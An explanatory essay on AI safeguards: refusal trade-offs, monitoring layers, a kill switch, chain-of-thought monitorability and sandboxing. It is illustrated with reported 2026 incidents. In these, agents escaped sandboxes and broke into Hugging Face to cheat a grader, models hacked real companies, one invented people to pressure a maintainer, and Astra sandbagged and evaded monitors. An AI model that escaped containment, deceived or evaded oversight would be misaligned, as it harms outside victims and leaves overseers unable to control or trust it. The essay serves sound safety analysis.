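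A refusal rule can fail even when users don't disguise their requests, because some requests have both good and bad uses. A network administrator and a burglar might both ask how to find the weak points in a company's computer system. If they use the same words, a rule based on the words must treat them alike. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, how they will use the answer, or what other safeguards exist.

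Suppose 990 honest administrators and 10 burglars send that request (again, the numbers are invented). A model that always answers helps all 10 burglars, and one that always refuses turns away all 990 administrators. Refusing at random half the time stops about 5 burglars and turns away about 495 administrators, and the burglars can ask again. Whatever the refusal rate, the model turns away 99 administrators for each burglar it stops.

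Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm. It could be worth turning away 99 biologists to stop one person from starting a pandemic, but hardly to stop a petty fraud. OpenAI similarly reserves hard rules mostly for serious matters such as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the law, and otherwise wants the model to assume good intentions. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking him to justify the business.

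Even when stricter refusals stop misuse, they can also block innocent requests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models refuse more innocent requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look very safe. Asking users why they want to know isn't enough, because a burglar can claim to be an administrator. To tell them apart, the developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the customer is or what else he has asked for.

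### Does better alignment help a rogue developer?

Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. On that definition, alignment can make a rogue developer more dangerous. They call this the bad principal problem, a principal being whoever the model acts for. Their argument, set out in steps, runs as follows:

1. Alignment training steers a model towards a target, and whoever runs the training sets that target.
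2. Better techniques bring the model closer to the target, whether the target is good or bad.
3. Some developers will want to do serious harm. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that wants AI for mass surveillance.
4. A model that follows such a developer's wishes more closely is more useful for the harm. It is also less likely to cause an accident that hurts the developer, who will be more willing to use it.
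5. Better alignment therefore increases the harm that such a developer can do.

The argument doesn't apply to a misusing customer. If a customer wants a weapon and the developer doesn't want him to have one, a model aligned with the developer is more likely to refuse. The argument also doesn't show that a rogue developer's model would be safe if it were misaligned, since a misaligned model might cause harm that nobody intended.

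Step 2 is the most open to dispute, because a harmful target might be harder to teach than a good one. The experiments by Khursheed and colleagues give little reason to expect that. Their methods readily taught a model to favour particular cheeses, and the reason the constitution gave for its rules made little difference.

Another experiment tested whether a good character would resist later training towards harm. Researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular format. After 60 rounds of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of that kind, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitution. After 120 rounds, the rates were about equal. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule did not cause the delay.

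In 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, such as that a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. gpt-oss-20b is small by current standards, and a larger model with more thorough training might resist for longer, but a rogue developer can keep training for as long as it likes.

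Even a developer that means no harm can make things worse by improving alignment only part of the way. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 million and benefit nobody else, while a catastrophe would cost society $1 billion, of which the developer would bear $100 million. The developer expects to profit if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. An improvement that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% would lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. That release would cost society an expected $50 million, for a gain of $10 million.

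Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is extremely valuable, because they expect that governments and developers can reduce these problems. Most of their remedies against a bad principal lie outside training. They would keep large computing clusters away from malicious developers and make weights harder to steal, since a thief who can retrain a model becomes its new principal.

### Can a model refuse its own developer?

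One reply to the bad-principal argument is that a developer can train a model to partly limit the developer itself. Anthropic has tried to do this by telling Claude, in its constitution, to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, people at the company who can instruct Claude but can't retrain it would find it harder to use the model for a power grab.

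Abiri (2026), a law professor, points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models. Anthropic also has models for specialised uses, and it told *TIME* that it would not necessarily train models for the US military with the same constitution. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri attributes those limits to Anthropic's contract, not its constitution.

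Anthropic also writes the constitution and can rewrite it. The model's refusal therefore fails the second condition as a control on Anthropic, because Anthropic can remove it. If Anthropic turned rogue, the refusal would fail the third condition as well. A developer that controls training could even plant a hidden loyalty to itself in the model.

Training a model to resist such changes would create a different danger. Developers need to be able to correct a model whose training has gone wrong, and a misaligned model might resist correction because it sincerely believed its developer was malicious. Mowshowitz welcomes a new section in the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and allows it to voice disagreement but not to resist.

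A model could both refuse harmful tasks and accept retraining. This seems the safer design if misalignment is the main worry, but it gives little protection against a rogue developer, who can train away each refusal.

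## Whom does runtime monitoring stop?

Runtime monitoring tries to catch both misusing customers and misaligned models at the developer's servers. When a customer gets a model to answer a harmful request, the answer has to pass through those servers before he can read it. When a model tries to attack another computer on its own, it has to send its commands from the same servers. The monitoring is a chain of checks that starts with software that takes little compute and reads almost everything, and ends with people looking at a few cases.

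### From filter to ban

A customer's request first reaches a filter, usually a small model that the developer has trained to recognise one kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons. The filter scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high. Another filter can score the answer while the main model is still writing it, and cut it off partway through.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that checks these activations for patterns that tend to go with harm. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe takes very little extra compute. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both use probes as a first check against jailbreaks, backed by classifiers that need more compute.

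Later checks need more computing power, so they usually run on less of the traffic. A reviewer model reads the recent conversation, including the chain of thought and any tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reads the rest of the record and decides whether to alert a person.

The developer can also review weeks of a customer's activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes how the company checks possible misuse after the fact against intelligence about known attackers. It can then lower an account's quota, make the user verify their identity again, or remove their access. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as high risk.

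Developers combine monitoring with vetted access. They check some customers' identity and work before those customers send anything, then apply looser filters to them.

| Stage | What it examines | Whom it mainly watches |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Requests and answers | Customers |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | Customers and the developer's own agents |
| Reviewer models | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | The developer's own agents |
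| Investigating agents | The full record, sometimes with network logs | The developer's own agents |
| Human responders | Alerts from the earlier stages | Both |
| Account review and bans | A customer's activity over time | Customers |
| Vetted access | A customer's identity and purpose | Customers |

The division is becoming less sharp. Since releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI has also monitored the model for misalignment whenever a customer uses it with tools (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In those sessions, either the customer or the model may be at fault.

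### How well do filters stop customers?

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a Claude model, with and without filters on its requests and answers. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by about 24%.

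Those are averages over many attempts, and a determined person needs only one approach that keeps working. Anthropic therefore put a filtered model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, an approach that works on nearly every harmful question in a field.

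*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the successor, which puts probes in front of the larger classifiers and judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. When Anthropic announced it, nobody had found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attempts. That is a considerable improvement, though Anthropic ran both evaluations itself and aimed the filters at a narrow set of dangers.

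The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards from outside. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. These times reflect each system's safeguards as a whole, so they can't show how much of the increase came from filters and how much from training.

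A filter that takes an expert seven hours to get past would deter most people but not a government. It still helps the other safeguards, because the failed attempts leave a long trail of blocked requests, and the developer can close the account before the attacker succeeds.

Sometimes the developer notices misuse only after the harm has begun. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It spotted the activity in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

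Claude's refusals and the request filters failed here, and account monitoring worked, but late. A late ban still helps a lot against a spying campaign, because the spies need to keep using the model. It helps much less if the customer needs only one answer, such as the missing step in growing a pathogen, because he keeps the answer after losing the account. For that kind of misuse, the developer depends on the filters.

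### Too many false alarms

Why not set the monitors to flag anything suspicious and let people sort it out? The difficulty is that malicious requests are very rare. Suppose customers send a billion requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a monitor catches 99% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) It then produces:

- 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 correct flags;
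- 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false flags.

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. Even perfect detection would add only 10 correct flags if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, so lowering that rate matters far more. At the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its newer filters, a billion innocent requests would still produce half a million refusals.

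This is the main reason for the chain. Suppose a reviewer model now examines every flagged request and forwards 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the innocent ones, and an investigating agent then does the same with the requests it forwards.

| After this stage | Malicious requests left | Innocent requests left | Share of flags that are correct | Malicious requests missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
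| First monitor | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Reviewer model | 941 | 10,000 | 9% | 59 |
| Investigating agent | 893 | 100 | 90% | 107 |

People can easily read 993 cases, and nearly all of them are worth reading. But the chain now misses 107 malicious requests instead of 10, because each stage can only throw cases out. The table also assumes that the stages err independently, which may not be true of real monitors.

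Looking at accounts instead of single requests helps more. Suppose the billion requests come from 10 million accounts that send 100 each, and 10 of them send all the malicious requests. A malicious account would collect about 99 flags, while an innocent one would rarely collect more than one. If the developer investigated every account with five or more flags, it would expect to find all 10 malicious accounts and less than one innocent account.

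In practice, false alarms are concentrated among users such as virologists and network defenders, who ask alarming questions all day and would collect flags as quickly as criminals. Attackers can also spread their activity across several models, accounts and platforms at once, and OpenAI says they already do. It wants AI companies to share signs of abuse faster, through the Frontier Model Forum or a similar body, because a single company sees only part of such an operation.

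### Vetted access

Developers can accommodate the virologist and the network defender by vetting them. OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable or permissive models. These can include proof of identity, legal declarations of intended use, minimum security standards and closer monitoring. If known defenders have separate access, a stranger's request for a working attack also becomes more suspicious, and the developer can treat it more strictly.

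At Astra's launch, OpenAI reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also delay some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

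Vetting checks the customer but not everyone who later uses the account. A criminal might steal a hospital's login, or an employee there might misuse it, and either would face looser filters. That is a good reason to monitor trusted accounts more closely, as OpenAI says it does, and to look for signs that somebody has taken one over.

### Watching the developer's own agents

A developer can tolerate more false alarms when monitoring its own agents than when monitoring customers. Wrongly pausing an experiment delays a researcher, while wrongly banning a hospital may lose the developer a customer. The number of alerts also seems manageable. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents that raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of sessions, and none at the highest level. Those figures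 don't measure how much the monitor missed.

OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a post of 29 October, sets out four layers, followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* give the details:

- **Layer 0** consists of probes, which OpenAI has tuned to miss as little as possible at the price of extra false alarms. A random 5% of the traffic that they pass goes to the next layer anyway.
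- **Layer 1** is a reviewer model that sees what the agent saw when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- **Layer 2** is an investigating agent that can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for emergencies, such as an escape, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
- **Layer 3** handles sensitive work. It compares the agent's record with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

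The random 5% sample is a check on the probes, because OpenAI does not yet know how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes miss all 20 instances of some behaviour, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Most of the instances would still go unreviewed, but OpenAI could learn that the probes fail to detect that behaviour.

Traffic from the reinforcement learning runs of the most advanced models and from employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

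When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because an engineer who is unsure can stop the model without first proving that something is wrong.

OpenAI used a gentler arrangement in the summer of 2026, when it tested a model for long tasks internally. The monitor could pause a session and alert the employee using the model, who could let it continue if the alarm seemed false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, an employee who wants to finish a task may judge alarms less carefully than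 a security team would.

### Would it have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after first leaving the sandbox. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes it could have interrupted the agents before they reached any outside service.

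The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. OpenAI ran the replay itself and, as Diario TI points out, nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew what had happened when it built the new system, which may have made the test easier to pass. Unlike a recording, live agents that noticed the monitoring might have hidden what they were doing or moved faster.

A real case in September is better evidence. Business Today reported that when a model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run was still going, so this time the responders could act. But this is only one successful case, and OpenAI might not know about any escapes that the monitors missed.

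### Stopping the model

An alert does nothing unless somebody can stop the model, and OpenAI's researchers run many different jobs on many machines. In November the company introduced a central off switch, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an ID for it from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run.
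2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model (the inference engine).
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to end it. The engine then refuses all further requests with that ID.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of rechecking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

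CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, not when the model misbehaves. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying, and it gives the teams another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could have about an hour before it is shut down. That would have been fast enough in July but might be too slow for an attack that takes ten minutes.

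Control Room also stops only the model's output. The rest of the job can keep running, and presumably so can any program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer.

Control Room's design accounts for tampering. The block sits in the inference engine, not in the researchers' code, which changes constantly. If Control Room fails or an attacker brings it down, the engines refuse every request, so a misaligned model would gain nothing by crashing it. The model would have to make the service approve a job that it should refuse, or run somewhere that the service doesn't reach. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI keeps checking for models that run outside the system. OpenAI has not published independent tests of either kind of evasion, or figures on how often it has used the switch or stopped a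 job by mistake.

### What does monitoring cost?

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add about 5% to the total.

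Either way, monitoring is expensive, and a developer in a hurry would like to avoid it. Before July, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest and left some runs that used tools unmonitored, including the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring only the runs expected to be risky saves money, but the developer will miss dangerous runs that it wrongly expected to be safe.

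### Can the monitors still read the model's reasoning?

A reviewer model gets much of its evidence from the agent's chain of thought. An agent about to cheat on a test will often write that it intends to, which makes it easy to catch. A model's monitorability is the extent to which its reasoning reveals its misbehaviour.

When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical account of the model, as calling the drop in monitorability "substantial". According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and while encouraging it to evade the monitors.

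In ordinary conditions, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did. When OpenAI encouraged evasion, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation (sandbagging) without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model can do these without writing much down.

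Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning contains, scoring 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability compared with Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. Forkast connects the loss of legibility with "recurrent depth", a design in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so more of its thinking never becomes text. OpenAI's safety overview does not give a cause for the loss.

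OpenAI stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The flags alone can't establish that Astra behaves better, because a model that is harder to catch would also receive fewer of them. If both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught Sol 80 times and Astra 40 times, the flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other evaluations look at what the model actually does, and they also favour Astra, so a real improvement is likely.

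Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that reading a model's reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning. To avoid such pressure, Khursheed and colleagues did not score the reasoning. The pressure can also be indirect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks monitors' flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a run. That seems reasonable, and ignoring the flags would be worse. But a developer that kept adjusting its training until the flags stopped could end up selecting a model whose misbehavior its monitors cannot catch.

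Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably be inadequate for OpenAI's current use of it.

Even then, the developer would have other ways to detect misbehaviour. Probes read the model's activations rather than its words, and an agent that leaves its sandbox has to open a network connection, which shows up in the logs whatever the agent wrote beforehand. The loss matters most for misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work, such as sandbagging or a small deliberate error in code. Automated investigators also struggle to catch it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a study of pre-release audits in which AI agents working alone missed subtle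 sabotage, and people had to read the transcripts themselves.

Runtime monitoring works best against a misaligned model that does something conspicuous over several hours. It offers much less assurance against a capable, patient model that knows how the monitors work.

### The developer who owns the monitor

Everything so far assumes that the developer wants to detect misbehavior. A rogue developer can switch its monitors off or weaken oversight in less obvious ways, such as raising the threshold for an alert or approving its own safety cases. It could direct Control Room as easily as OpenAI does now, and a customer or regulator outside the company would probably see no difference.

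According to Axios, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July, but it did not use them in the internal test. OpenAI ran a dangerous model without controls it already had, even though it did not want to cause harm and had a lot to lose. A developer with something to hide would have even less reason to turn such controls on.

Monitoring records could still be useful against a rogue developer if somebody else held them, or could check that they were complete.

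### The thief who runs the model without it

When a thief steals a model's weights, the filters, account reviews and Control Room stay on the developer's servers. Probes read activations inside the model, but they are also separate software, and the thief has no reason to run them.

OpenAI acknowledges in its cybersecurity plan that responsible release requires internal security against theft as well as user-facing safeguards. A theft does more harm the more the developer relies on monitoring. If a developer leaves a dangerous ability in the model and relies on filters to keep customers from using it, a thief gets that ability without the filters.

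## Whom does sandboxing stop?

A secure sandbox keeps the model from reaching whatever it would damage, so unlike monitoring, it doesn't depend on somebody recognising the harm and reacting in time. It also works regardless of the model's aims, so it suits a developer who isn't sure that alignment training has succeeded.

A language model by itself only produces text. To edit a file or open a web page, it writes a command that another program carries out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute these commands. A sandbox therefore limits what the model's commands can do, but it doesn't limit the model's reasoning or the text it writes.

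### The layers, from the inside out

OpenAI confines its research models with restricted permissions, virtual machines and network perimeters. If an agent were assigned to fix a bug in a payroll program, for example, each layer would limit what it could access.

The innermost layer is the agent's permissions. Its account might let it read and change the program's source code, but not open the salary records or give itself new permissions. In one internal test, OpenAI found that a model had tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines. It failed, presumably because its permissions didn't cover them, but it started exploring other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. An agent that inherits all its user's permissions often has more access than its task requires.

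The next layer is the virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one, called the host. One host can run many virtual machines, each with its own files and memory. If the payroll agent gets past its permissions and takes full control of its virtual machine, it still can't access the host or the other agents' virtual machines. The developer can delete the virtual machine when the job ends.

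The network perimeter is the outermost layer, a set of rules that control which connections may enter or leave a cluster of computers. If the perimeter blocks the internet, an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine might damage the developer's own systems, but it can't reach outside systems such as a hospital's. The same rules can keep the agent off the developer's other internal networks and limit outgoing data, which helps protect the weights.

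Every layer needs some openings, because an agent that could neither receive nor send anything would be useless. For example, the payroll agent may need an extra software package, so the developer lets it request one from an internal service. If that service has an internet connection, the perimeter is only as secure as the service. If many agents use the service, they may also find a way to communicate with each other through it.

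### What happened in 2026

In some of the best-documented incidents of 2026, the sandbox had a gap or the testers had chosen to leave internet access on, so the model did not have to break out.

| Incident | Was the internet cut off? | Extent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluations, July | Yes, in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested | About 17,600 actions, by Hugging Face's count | Break-ins at Hugging Face, at four other services and inside OpenAI |
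| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic thought so, but it was open | 6 of 141,006 runs | Break-ins at three organisations |
| AISI's cyber evaluation, 25–28 July | No, deliberately | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | No real-world harm found |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Yes, apart from a fault in configuration | One model | Limited access to the live internet |

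The count of actions comes from Tech Wire Asia (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports the four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage in July. Its agents had been passing messages to each other since May. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network. By 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

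The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept attacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

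Persistence like this makes escape from a sandbox more likely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In an invented example, each escape attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independently of the others. An agent that makes 50 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of escaping. With 1,000 such agents, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. In July the agents also shared what they had found, so one agent's success could let many others escape.

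OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. That is true but incomplete, because some of its staff had evidence much earlier that the sandbox leaked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert flagged related activity, and the responders decided not to halt the evaluation.

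After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service that the agents had been abusing and restarted its cyber evaluations. The agents used new flaws to get back onto the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the repair. Those flaws don't explain why OpenAI put the model back in much the same environment. According to OpenAI, the people who led the repair did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

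Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the early warnings and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### When the door was open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April, while they were supposed to be attacking fictional companies. The models didn't have to escape from anything, because they already had internet access. Anthropic had told them they had none, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that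 ran the test environment, had left them connected.

The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to go further. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but talked itself out of the idea.
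- An unreleased test model broke into one company's application, later concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had noticed anything.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the start of each attack, since the models had good reason to think everything they could reach was part of the exercise, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7's later conduct.

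The false statement in the prompt may have made things worse, because a model that believes it is in a sealed simulation has no reason to check whose computer it is attacking. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

Only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, but a large developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests. Checking the connections manually beforehand could have prevented all six break-ins.

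OpenAI's incident of 20 September also began with a configuration fault, but the model played a more active part. It exploited the fault to get outside an offline training environment, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors caught this one within minutes. OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening its barriers, so the episode suggests that even a developer that is looking for gaps will miss some.

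*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* says OpenAI's agents reportedly also hacked an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

### When the testers left it open on purpose

On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been testing seven models on a hacking exercise. It had given them internet access so they could download tools and so the results would show what a capable human attacker could do with the same models. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

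Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Scientific American reports that the agents did not break out of AISI's virtual machines, and AISI says that none of them tried. The sandbox protected the institute's other systems, as intended, but it did not protect the maintainer, whom the agents could reach through access that AISI had left open. A report that a sandbox "held" is therefore of little use unless readers know whom the sandbox was built to protect.

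AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and concedes that it was too slow to revisit the decision as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, instead of granting it by default. It is also checking that each exercise has an intended solution, because in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going out of bounds.

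On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing firm reported more cases of OpenAI and Anthropic models attacking outside systems during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced programs' permanent permissions. It designed the new network so that compromising one program or service would not be enough to give a model internet access. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

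OpenAI also made a larger change, removing access to the live internet from frontier training. Agents now practise on a stored copy of part of the web, and their browsers and coding tools connect only to that copy. They may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, after the September incident, the company paused its frontier training again and set teams of its best hacking models to attack the barriers. The teams did not find a route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find ways out of virtual machines, and ways for agents on separate machines to pass messages. OpenAI fixed what it could, sent patches to the makers of the open-source software involved, and resumed training on 1 October. It has set aside computing power to run these attacks continuously,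 and now considers their results when deciding whether a training run is safe enough to proceed.

Testing of this kind is much better than a single inspection because each new model may find flaws that the last one couldn't. But finding no route that models "could easily exploit while hiding" is a weaker result than finding no route at all. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI expects future models might find weaknesses it doesn't know about. Using models as testers also carries some risk, since a misaligned one might find a flaw and not report it.

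OpenAI's conclusion that it can't rely on sandboxing alone follows fairly directly from the July incident. Improving a sandbox lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, but a developer can also reduce the number of attempts. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attacks on the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. In the invented example above, a hundredfold cut would reduce the number of attempts from 50,000 to 500 and the chance of an escape from about 99% to about 5%.

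That result is encouraging about models that cheat because they are too persistent. It is much weaker evidence about a model that deliberately conceals its aims, which might follow such instructions only until it found a way out. The sandbox has to be strong enough to hold that model even if it rarely tries to escape.

### Why not cut off everything?

Most of what an agent needs to do useful work is also what it would need to cause harm. An agent that books flights needs a live website and a way to pay, and one that repairs a company's servers needs access to them.

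A stored copy of the web solves part of the problem. A model can use it to learn to search and fill in forms, but the copy can't confirm a booking. OpenAI intends to release many of these models as agents that use the real internet, so those models will leave the offline environment when they are deployed.

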